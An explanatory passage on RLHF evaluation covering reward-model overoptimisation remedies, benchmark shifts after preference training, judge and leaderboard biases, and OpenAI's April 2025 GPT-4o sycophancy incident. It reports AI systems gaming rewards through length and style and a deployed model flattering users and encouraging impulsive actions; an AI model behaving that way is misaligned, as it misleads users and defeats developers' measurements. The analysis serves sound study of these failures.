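Instead of keeping the policy close to the old preference data, a team can collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers and train the reward model again. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to $k$ rounds of equal length, with a new reward model in each:

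$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

With the invented values, a single run to $d = 12.2$ gains nothing, while four rounds covering the same total distance would gain 6.8. The formula assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, so each round gains as much as the first. That is probably too optimistic, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy. In each round, a seven-billion-parameter reward model supplied labels for 1,000 prompts. The retrained reward models agreed better with the gold reward and overoptimisation decreased, but for most methods the gains diminished after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Some variants restart the policy in each round, so the distances don't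 add up as the formula assumes, and the experiment tests the formula only loosely.

Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked far better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Restarting the policy from its original version in every round was the most reliable choice, because a policy that had already overoptimised often failed to recover. However, each restart discards what the policy had learned.

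Retraining corrects errors that the annotators can see. If they prefer padded answers, new labels will repeat the mistake. The simulation can't show this because its labels come from the same gold reward that measures success. New human labels also take time and money in every round, whereas the other remedies reuse existing data.

### Choosing when to stop

A team can also leave the curve as it is and try to stop near the peak. Constrained optimisation, which Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023, starts by estimating the proxy reward at which quality begins to fall. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with a single reward model. The team uses a preliminary PPO run without a KL penalty to find the proxy reward at which the gold reward peaks. The main run then brings the proxy reward to that level and no higher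 while staying as close as possible to the starting policy, using a weight that adjusts automatically during training. In the invented example, the target would be a proxy reward of 4.5.

The method replaces a guess about the KL coefficient with a measurement, but the preliminary run requires gold scores. The right target may also change with a new policy or reward model. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) needs fewer gold scores because it doesn't train the policy. It combines models when answers are generated, and sets their weights using a small calibration sample scored by a gold reward.

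Stopping early requires an evaluation that the training doesn't optimise. Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each part, using one for reinforcement learning and the other to check the result. Both scores rose at first, but Lambert recounts that after about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model no longer carried over to the second. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both reward models were pretrained on the same data, so the second may have shared some of the first one's errors, and the problem may have shown up late in its scores. A check by human raters, or by a model with different pretraining and different labels, would be more independent.

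*InfoRM* (2024) offers a warning sign of overoptimisation that doesn't require a second reward model. It trains the reward model to discard information irrelevant to preferences, then looks for unusual patterns in the compressed representations of the policy's answers. The paper reports that this indicator detects overoptimisation on many datasets. But an unusual answer can also be good, so a team would still want to read some answers before ending a run.

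The stopping point does not have to be exact. On the invented curve, any KL divergence between 9 and 42 keeps more than 90% of the peak gold reward, so a few evaluations during training would be enough to find a good checkpoint. But the gold reward on that curve never exceeds 1.79. Reaching 3.09 would take the better reward model, with $b = 0.3$. A team that switched to that model but kept its old KL limit of 20 would stop well before the new peak.

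## Why preference training moves MMLU, GSM8K and similar benchmarks unevenly

The gold reward in the last section represented the quality of a chat answer. MMLU and GSM8K measure something narrower, whether a letter or number matches an answer key, and a preference reward doesn't use that key. Preference training can still change these scores a lot, and a single run can raise one benchmark score while lowering another.

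### What a preference reward can and cannot change

Preference training adds little stored knowledge, which is most of what MMLU tests. Suppose a question asks which court decided a particular case, and the policy has never learned the answer. The preference pairs are about blue skies and the capital of France, so they don't contain it. Policy-gradient training can only reinforce answers that the policy samples, and reinforcing a lucky guess on one question doesn't help with the next.

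Preference training can do more for GSM8K, where a policy can often do every step of a problem but makes mistakes in some attempts. Suppose it solves a problem in 40% of attempts, and the reward model scores correct working 0.2 points higher than faulty working. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the exact solution given earlier multiplies the odds of a correct attempt by $e^2$, or 7.4, which raises the success rate to 83%. The success rate on new problems also rises if the policy has learned a general habit, such as writing out each calculation. If the reward model scores fluent working higher than correct working, the success rate can fall just as quickly.

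The score also depends on whether the policy answers at all, and on whether the scoring program can find its answer:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{answers}) \times P(\text{readable} \mid \text{answers}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{readable})$$

Suppose a policy attempts 99% of questions before training, the scoring program can read 90% of its answers, and 85% of those are correct. Its score is 75.7%. After training, the policy refuses a few more questions, follows the format almost perfectly and makes more mistakes, so the three figures become 97%, 99% and 82%. The score rises to 78.7%, although the policy has become worse at solving the problems.

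Some evaluators score multiple-choice tests such as MMLU by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the four answer letters. Others let the model reason in writing and then extract a letter from its response, so their scores also depend on that reasoning and on how the model formats its answer.

### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues found in 2022 that training InstructGPT with PPO lowered its scores on several public language tests. These included SQuAD and DROP, which ask questions about a passage, HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, and a French-to-English translation test. They called this loss an alignment tax, a cost in capability that a developer pays for better behaviour. To reduce it, they mixed ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement-learning updates, which adds one term to the KL-penalised objective given earlier:

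$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

This term increases the training objective when the policy still predicts pretraining text $z$ well. With it, InstructGPT overtook GPT-3, the model it started from, on HellaSwag, but still trailed on DROP, SQuAD and translation. A stronger KL penalty worked less well and reduced reward more. A likely reason is that the penalty only limits how far the policy moves on the prompts used in training, which included little translation, while the pretraining text covers much more.

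The tax also depended on model size and on whether the prompt included worked examples. Bai and colleagues reported that RLHF lowered their small models' scores, but that their two largest models improved when the prompt had no worked examples and scored about the same when it did. Worked examples show a model what kind of answer to give, so the larger models may have gained mainly from understanding the task without them.

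OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report compares the model before and after post-training. The model's average score on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams rose from 73.7% to 74.0%, but its calibration on a subset of MMLU became much worse. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 70% probability are correct 70% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.007 to 0.074.

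Reward optimisation can produce this combination. If the reward is 0.2 points higher for the model's most likely option than for the others, that option's probability rises from 0.70 to 0.95 at $\beta = 0.1$. The model still picks the same option, so its accuracy doesn't change, but it is now far too confident. OpenAI did not establish that this happened to GPT-4.

### Scores after each training stage

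Developers of fully open models now publish a checkpoint and scores for each stage of post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models from the Allen Institute for AI that go through supervised fine-tuning on example answers (SFT), then DPO, which is the preference stage, and then reinforcement learning. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes Swiss models for which reinforcement learning comes before DPO. In both projects, the reinforcement-learning stage relies largely on rewards that a program can check (covered in the section on training without a learned reward model).

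| Benchmark | What it tests | OLMo 3 7B Instruct: SFT → DPO → RL | Apertus 1.5 70B: SFT → RL → DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 67.1 → 69.1 → 69.1 | 75.1 → 72.0 → 77.2 |
| PopQA | Short factual questions | 16.5 → 20.7 → 14.1 | not in the table |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 30.0 → 37.9 → 40.4 | 32.8 → 32.1 → 31.2 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | not in the table | 78.6 → 84.7 → 84.8 |
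| MATH | Competition maths | 65.1 → 79.6 → 87.3 | 38.0 → 45.8 → 52.8 |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning tasks | 51.0 → 69.3 → 71.2 | 72.4 → 75.2 → 66.7 |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 81.7 → 82.0 → 85.6 | 83.5 → 90.8 → 89.8 |
| AlpacaEval | Chat answers, scored by a model | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 | 22.6 → 25.9 → 59.4 |

DPO raised AlpacaEval scores most in both models, by 21.5 and 33.5 points. In AlpacaEval, a language model judges which of two answers is better, so the benchmark resembles the training signal. MATH scores also rose in both models. MMLU rose by a few points, GSM8K hardly changed, and BBH rose 18 points in one model but fell more than eight in the other.

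DPO raised Apertus 70B's average score across 37 benchmarks from 55.3 to 61.2, but it lowered the model's scores on BBH, on a set of small programming tasks called HumanEval (91.8 to 88.6), and on a multilingual version of GSM8K (70.3 to 67.7).

MMLU scores move even less in some other models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 on 20 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. OLMo 2 scored 56% as a base model, 56% after SFT, 58% after DPO and 57% at the end of training, while Tulu 3 scored 63%, 63% and 64% after its three stages. With 1,140 questions, each score has a margin of error of nearly three points, so these results are compatible with no change. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, OLMo 2 rose from 68% to 77% during SFT and then stayed there through DPO.

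The OLMo versions that write a long chain of reasoning before answering start from much higher scores. DPO lowered MMLU by 0.1 points in both sizes. It lowered MATH from 94.4 to 92.4 in the smaller model but raised it from 95.6 to 95.9 in the larger. It also lowered IFEval by two to three points in both, and reinforcement learning then raised it by more than that.

Ettinger and colleagues built many of the Instruct model's preference pairs by taking the chosen answer from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. About a tenth of the prompts were maths problems. Because the pairs mostly contrast a capable model with a weak one, the Instruct model's large MATH gain is not evidence that training on people's preferences improves mathematical ability. When the team instead used the usual method, in which a language model judges answers from a pool of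 models, upgrading the judge and the pool gave no gains and even hurt performance.

### Testing the explanations for the losses

Reinforcement learning lowered Apertus 70B's MMLU score by 3.1 points, and DPO then raised it by 5.2. Preference pairs are unlikely to have taught the model hundreds of academic facts, so it probably had most of that knowledge all along and expressed it less well after reinforcement learning. This fits poorly with the explanation that the InstructGPT repair suggests, which is that models forget what they learned in pretraining. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares six base models with their post-trained versions, similarly argues that post-training changes how models read out what they represent.

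Forgetting is a more plausible explanation for the drop in PopQA scores, though a change in answer length could also cause it. In all four OLMo 3 models with published stages, the score rose during DPO and fell during reinforcement learning, by 6.6 points in the 7B Instruct model. PopQA counts an answer as correct if it contains the expected name, so answers that mention several names are more likely to pass. If DPO made answers longer and reinforcement learning made them shorter, the score would rise and fall without any change in knowledge. Nobody has tested this by scoring answers of equal length.

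The evidence is clearer that some losses and gains come from following instructions. In one of the OLMo team's experiments on SFT data, adding instruction-following examples to a base mix raised GSM8K from 30.1 to 42.2, while adding maths examples raised it only to 39.7. On the harder MATH problems, maths data helped more, raising the score from 6.6 to 14.2, compared with 7.9 for instruction-following data. MMLU stayed between 49.9 and 53.4 in every mix. For a model at that level, then, doing what the question asked mattered heavily for GSM8K and very little for MMLU. The experiment used one model per mix and didn't involve preference training, so it shows what the benchmarks are sensitive to but not what DPO does.

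Answer length may explain the BBH loss. The average answer from Apertus 70B on three chat benchmarks shrank from 367 to 253 tokens during reinforcement learning, when BBH rose, and then grew to 495 during the preference stage, when BBH fell. But this is only one model, and the 8B version gained two points on BBH during DPO.

Lambert and Calandra suggest more broadly that reinforcement learning can reduce performance on tasks that the training data do not cover. The loss in translation performance fits this explanation, as do the gains on MATH where the preference data included maths. Chat quality can also fall as scores on tasks with checkable answers rise. When the OLMo team extended reinforcement learning for its 32B reasoning model, the score on IFBench, a test of precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, while AlpacaEval fell from 74.2 to 69.1. The R-Align experiments showed the reverse,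 with a policy that gained on judged chat benchmarks and lost on those with answer keys.

Refusals are another possible cause, since they count as errors on a benchmark. Xu and colleagues report that refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones rose sharply during the alignment stages. Refusals can't have lowered MMLU scores much, though, because those scores rose during DPO at both model sizes.

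### Prompts, answer extraction and length limits

Two teams can give the same finished model very different scores. The table compares the OLMo team's results for its own models with those Xu and colleagues obtained.

| Model | Evaluated by | MMLU | MATH | BBH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | OLMo team | 69.1 | 87.3 | 71.2 | 40.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | Apertus team | 67.1 | 59.4 | 58.9 | 31.5 |
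| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | OLMo team | 80.9 | 93.4 | 84.0 | 48.6 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | Apertus team | 80.1 | 65.3 | 63.2 | 35.3 |

Changing the evaluator changed MATH scores by 28 points for both models, about twice the effect of DPO on the smaller one, but changed MMLU scores by two points or less. The OLMo team allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer and used flexible matching, which accepts a correct result written in different ways. Differences in prompts, token limits and extraction rules probably account for most of the gap, though the reports don't isolate their effects.

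Scores for the same model can also differ within one report. Xu and colleagues give OLMo 3 7B Instruct 59.4% on MATH but 77.2% on MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH problems. Their 70B model scores 88.6% on HumanEval in the comparison of training stages and 70.3% in the comparison with other developers' models, while its MMLU scores in the two tables differ by less than a point. Anyone who took the "before" score from one table and the "after" score from the other would see an 18-point change that training did not cause.

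A length limit can reverse the apparent effect of a training stage. *Limite 1B* (2026) reports results for a small reasoning model with context limits of about 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. On one maths benchmark from 2026, DPO lowered the score by 2.3 points under the shorter limit but raised it by 7.7 under the longer one. Reinforcement learning, the next stage, raised the score by 10.6 points under the shorter limit but lowered it by 2.0 under the longer one. Plausibly, DPO made the model's working longer and more accurate, so more attempts reached the shorter limit, and reinforcement learning then shortened the working. The two sets of runs also differed in how many requests the system handled at once, so the limit may not be the only cause.

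### Sampling error

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked. If a model has accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent questions, the 95% margin is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. At 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is $1.96 \times \sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 1319}$, or 2.2 percentage points. MMLU has roughly 14,000 questions, which gives a margin of 0.8 points at 70%. A one-point change is therefore less likely to be noise on MMLU than on GSM8K. On the 30 problems of one year's AIME, a model at 50% has a margin of 18 points.

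Two checkpoints of one model answer the same questions, which makes their difference more precise than these margins suggest. If the later checkpoint gets $g$ questions right that the earlier one got wrong, and loses $l$ that the earlier one got right, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\,g + l - (g-l)^2/n\,}}{n}$$

Suppose that after preference training, a model correctly answers 100 GSM8K questions it used to get wrong, and misses 60 it used to get right. Its score rises by 3.0 points, with a margin of error of 1.9 points if we compare the answers question by question. If we treat the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the margin is about 3 points and the gain looks doubtful. Most reports give only the two total scores, so readers can't calculate the smaller margin. They also can't see the 60 newly missed questions, which a developer looking for an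 alignment tax would want to read.

Models that sample their answers also score differently each time they are tested. Ettinger and colleagues ran 14 models three times and found an average standard deviation of 0.22 points on MMLU, 0.25 on MATH, 0.88 on IFEval and 1.48 on GPQA. Repeating a test reduces this variation, so they ran each AIME problem 32 times, but the test still has only 30 problems. The standard errors in *Limite 1B* come from 32 repetitions and measure only the variation between attempts. None of these figures includes a third source of error, the difference between two training runs with the same settings, which a developer could measure only by training again.

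### Contamination and wrong answer keys

A model that has seen a test question during training may recall the answer. To guard against this, the OLMo team splits each test question into overlapping sequences of eight tokens and removes any training example that contains at least half of them. For a 40-token question, that means at least 17 of the 33 sequences. The method catches copies but misses careful paraphrases, since changing every eighth token leaves no matching sequence.

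Contamination can raise a model's starting score and also create a false gain during post-training. Ettinger and colleagues cite work suggesting that when earlier training data contain the test, meaningless rewards can raise the score as much as correct ones, presumably by making the model more likely to repeat what it has memorised. They also cite a case in which fixing the prompt template helped more than reinforcement learning did. Most open-weight developers don't release their pretraining data, so outsiders can't rule out either problem.

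Wrong answer keys, by contrast, lower the scores of good models. All 14 base models that Xu and colleagues tested scored higher on GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of the GSM8K test set, than on the original, by between 0.8 and 4.0 points. Qwen3.5 27B went from 87.3% to 91.2%, so its apparent error rate fell by almost a third. Qwen3.5 9B went from 87.0% to 89.9%. The gap between the two models grew from 0.3 to 1.3 points because faulty questions had hidden part of it.

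Whether a training stage appears to help can depend on the version of the benchmark. DPO raised Apertus 70B's score by 0.1 on GSM8K but lowered it by 3.8 on GSM8K-Platinum. The two tests share most of their questions, so corrected answer keys alone are unlikely to explain the gap. The prompts or scoring may also have differed. Xu and colleagues did not use GSM8K-Platinum during development or to choose checkpoints, so its result is less likely to reflect tuning to the test.

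### What MMLU and GSM8K still separate

Among small open models, both benchmarks remain informative. In the Apertus comparison, GSM8K scores for models with seven to nine billion parameters range from 62.7 to 94.8. Among stronger open models the differences have mostly disappeared, as results from the same comparison show:

| Benchmark | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3.5 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
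| GSM8K | 94.9 | 96.3 | 96.3 |
| MMLU | 87.6 | 89.5 | 90.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 71.1 | 81.9 | 84.8 |
| GPQA | 58.5 | 61.8 | 72.1 |
| MATH-500 | 75.0 | 89.6 | 96.4 |

Llama and Gemma score 1.4 points apart on GSM8K, and each score has a margin of error of about one point. MMLU still ranks the three models, but their scores are within three points of each other. The gap between Llama and Gemma is almost 14 points on both GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

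Developers have changed their tests accordingly. The OLMo team removed benchmarks it considered saturated or noisy, and GSM8K is not in its final suite. It kept MMLU and added GPQA, recent AIME papers, and newer tests of coding and logic. The choice of benchmark affects whether a comparison of training stages shows progress. On MATH, the 32B reasoning model scored 95.6 after SFT, 95.9 after DPO, and 96.1 and 96.2 after two lengths of reinforcement learning, which looks like little progress. On AIME 2025, the same checkpoints scored 66.2, 70.7, 72.5 and 78.1.

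New competition exams reduce the risk of contamination for a while, but models can soon score near the maximum on these too. *Limite 1B* reports a score above 91% on AIME 2026 for a model with about one billion parameters.

A harder benchmark doesn't help if it scores answers incorrectly. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems and scores each proposed fix by running tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. In at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark), the tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that rejects other correct fixes, so near the top of the scale, a higher score may reflect memorization rather than better programming.

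## Evaluation by human votes, model judges and user ratings

MMLU and GSM8K have answer keys, but nobody can write one for a request such as "explain to my six-year-old why the sky is blue". Lambert and Calandra note that scores on the older benchmarks correlated poorly with the quality of chat models, so researchers introduced evaluations in which either people or language models rate an answer or choose the better of two. Companies with a chat product can also count how often users approve of its answers.

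Human votes, model judges and user ratings measure chat quality more directly than MMLU does. But they collect nearly the same information as the preference pairs used in training, so they can have the same errors as the reward.

### How votes become ratings

Chatbot Arena opened in 2023, later became LMArena, and took the name Arena in January 2026. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. In June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes.

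A model's plain win rate depends on which opponents it faced. The site therefore fits the Bradley-Terry model, as reward-model training does, but gives each chat model one strength $\beta$ instead of scoring each answer. Model A beats model B with probability $\sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B)$. Multiplying the strengths by about 174 puts them on the scale used for chess ratings, where a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A's predicted chance of beating C is 76%, even if the two have never been compared directly.

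That prediction assumes that voters' preferences are transitive and that the prompts stay similar. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that non-English prompts rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. They also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped receiving new comparisons, so those models' ratings reflected an older mix of prompts. LMArena weights votes to correct for some models appearing more often than others. In July 2025 it improved this weighting, which widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025).

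### Model judges

Votes take time to collect, so teams testing many checkpoints use a language model as the judge. In MT-Bench, the judge grades answers to 80 two-turn questions. In AlpacaEval, it compares each answer with one from a reference model. Arena-Hard does the same with 500 difficult prompts from the Arena.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) describes how Arena-Hard scores a model. The judge writes its own answer to each prompt, compares the tested model's answer with one from an early version of GPT-4, and rates the difference on a five-point scale. It then repeats the comparison with the answers in the opposite order, in case it favours whichever comes first. A Bradley-Terry fit turns the 1,000 judgements into a score.

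Model judges agree with human voters much better about how models rank than about which of two answers is better. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge, using Arena-Hard's instructions, on hard prompts from the Arena. It picked the voter's choice in only 67.7% of comparisons, but its ranking of 20 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.96 with the voters' ranking. Averaging over many comparisons cancels a judge's random errors but not its consistent preferences, such as one for longer answers.

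### When the reward model and the judge both favour length

Suppose a reward model and a judge both score an answer by its quality, plus one point each time its length doubles. Before training, the policy uses 50 tokens to explain why the sky is blue. After training, it uses 200 and adds a false claim that the sky reflects the ocean, which lowers the quality by 0.5 points. The reward rises by 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 points. If the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, it prefers the new answer 82% of the time. Readers who cared only about quality would prefer it 38% of the time. A team that saw both scores rise might take the judge's score as independent evidence that the answer improved, even though both scores favor length.

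A shared bias can make two measures agree more as each becomes less valid. Suppose answer quality, answer length, the reward model's noise and the judge's noise are all independent, each with a variance of 1. The table shows the correlations when the reward model and the judge both ignore length and when both give it the same weight as quality.

| | Reward with judge | Either score with quality |
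|---|---|---|
| Both ignore length | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Both favour length | 0.67 | 0.58 |

Human voters can also favor longer answers. Frick and colleagues' comparison includes a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which, judging by its name, prefers the longer answer. On hard prompts, it matched 59.8% of votes, slightly more than the 59.3% matched by Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a very large reward model. On questions with checkable answers, however, the baseline's average accuracy was 46%, compared with Nemotron's 61%, a difference that testing only against votes would have missed.

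### Controlling for length and style

One remedy is to estimate how much style affects votes and remove that effect from the ratings. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the organisation that then ran the Arena, adds style terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma^\top z\big)$$

Here $z$ lists the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages, and $\gamma$ gives the effect of each difference. LMSYS divides each difference by the sum of the two values before normalising it. A 20-token difference in length therefore becomes 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500.

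Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, and the others ranged from 0.019 to 0.031. If the normalisation divides by the standard deviation, as is usual, an answer with a length advantage of one standard deviation would win 56% of votes between equally strong models. That advantage is worth about 43 rating points, roughly the gap between the best and worst of the nine models that Frick and colleagues trained with different reward models. The table shows how the control changed the ranks of four models.

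| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Length-controlled AlpacaEval applies the same idea to a model judge. It divides the difference in length between the two answers by the standard deviation of that difference, then applies the tanh function, which flattens out for large differences. Twenty extra tokens therefore count the same whether the answers are short or long, unlike in the Arena's version.

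Regression can't fully separate the effect of an answer's length on votes from the effect of qualities that tend to accompany length. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate. Controlling for style may therefore remove some real quality from a model's rating. It also doesn't remove the effects of style features left out of the regression. Arena later added emojis and tone, and found that very positive answers won 64% of votes against neutral ones. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except "negative". With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

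When Frick and colleagues used style-controlled ratings for their trained models, reward-model accuracy on human votes predicted the ratings slightly less well, while accuracy on checkable answers predicted them as well as before. This would happen if the reward models gave higher scores to the styles that voters prefer, but nine models are too few to confirm it.

### What model judges reward

Feuer and colleagues had Arena-Hard's judge rate completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness as well as give an overall verdict. Across four judges, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. The style figure is hard to interpret because the same judge gave both scores and may have given a high style score to any answer it rated highly overall.

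Their experiment with altered answers avoids that problem. They took the answers of a strong eight-billion-parameter model, changed one aspect of them at a time, and measured how much the model's Arena-Hard score dropped.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

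The changes aren't equally large, because a false fact may affect only one sentence while sarcasm affects the whole answer. But a user who acts on the false fact may be worse off than one who reads a rude but correct answer, and the judge's penalties don't reflect that.

The researchers also tested how DPO affected judged and unjudged scores. They applied DPO to three models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, and combined 19 benchmarks with known answers into three measures. The table shows the changes, in points.

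| Fine-tuning data before DPO | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

The changes in instruction following are within the margin of error, but the losses in knowledge are probably real. The largest gains were on Arena-Hard, the only test with a judge similar to the model that labelled the training data. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, the source of the DPO pairs, and Arena-Hard's standard judge was another version of GPT-4.

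Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges' preferences do not correlate with concrete measures of knowledge, safety and instruction following, but their own comparison of leaderboards found some correlation. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM. The last two are collections of tests with known answers. With so few models, the 95% interval for the 0.40 correlation runs from −0.42 to 0.86, so the true correlation could be fairly strong.

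The 2026 tests described earlier, by Mukherjee and Sitaram and in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, suggest that superficial features still mislead newer judges.

### Choosing the variant that voters like best

A developer can optimise for votes without training on them, by testing several versions of a model and publishing the one with the highest rating. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on the Arena between January and March 2025, in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

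Choosing the highest of several noisy ratings exaggerates quality, just as best-of-N exaggerates reward. The paper's simulated gain is about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena replied that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between variants, and estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports Arena's estimate. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would be rated about 14 points too high.

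Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice. It received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap could have been noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap slightly wider than the combined margin of error.

Arena argues that the selection bias disappears as new votes arrive, and that it is good to help developers find their best model. New votes do remove the luck in a rating. But a variant that wins because its tone is more cheerful will keep winning, and the rating doesn't show whether its answers are also more accurate. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the tested version of Llama 4 Maverick was a "customized model to optimize for human preference". This experimental version fell in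 the ranking after Arena controlled for tone.

Developers may also train on prompts and votes from the Arena. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data, with 0%, 30% and 70% from the Arena. The model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Arena-Hard was 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% respectively, a relative gain of 112% from the first mixture to the last. Its MMLU score was 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Arena objected that the result came from a model judge on 500 fixed prompts, so it doesn't show how much human votes would have changed. The objection is fair, but the experiment still shows how much a judged score can improve when the training data resemble the test.

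Of the prompts that Cohere received through the Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. In July 2025 LMArena strengthened its filter for repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes. In its reply to the paper, Arena also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's rating as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

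### When preference is close to the goal

Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU score as a sign that the gains from Arena data were narrow. But MMLU would probably have stayed flat even if the model had become much better at explaining things to six-year-olds, because that requires no new academic facts. Singh and colleagues themselves accept that multiple-choice tests don't reflect open-ended use. When someone asks for an explanation suited to a six-year-old, their judgement of the answer is close to what the developer is trying to improve. LMArena defends voting on these grounds, describing human preferences as subjective, diverse and essential to building better AI.

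Style can also be part of quality. A clear layout helps someone follow a recipe, and most people probably don't want sarcasm from an assistant, so a rating adjusted to remove every effect of style would miss some of what users value.

Changing the questions is one way to test whether a chat model is better or has only learned to match a judge's preferences. Feuer and colleagues replaced Arena-Hard's prompts with questions from non-technical forums such as AskHistorians, and the ranking of models hardly changed. The models' conversational skill may have carried over to the new topics, or the judge may have been responding to a style that each model uses everywhere. Experts in history would have to check the answers to find out.

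Votes are most trustworthy when users can judge an answer by reading it, as with a birthday poem. A user who asks for the date of a treaty usually can't tell whether the answer is right. Personal advice is even harder to judge, because a user may like an answer at first and regret following it later.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it pleased users at the expense of honest or useful answers. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

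OpenAI published two accounts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), says the company trains its chat models with several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed the use of memory and newer data.

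Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably added to the shift because they can favour agreeable answers.

An invented example shows how a modest change of weight can have this effect. A user asks whether to put all their savings into a doubtful business. The primary reward scores a candid answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, while the user-rating signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If the user-rating signal has a weight of 0.4, the candid answer leads by 0.1. With a KL coefficient of 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the candid answer becomes 2.7 times as probable as the flattering one. If the weight rises to 0.8, the flattering answer leads by 0.1 and becomes 2.7 times as probable as the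 candid one. OpenAI has not published its weights.

The checks before release gave little warning. The new model generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts covering areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, in which the company gave the model to a small number of them and looked at their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used ChatGPT. But thumbs-up ratings were part of both the new reward and the A/B test, so a model that had learned to win approval through flattery could do well on both.

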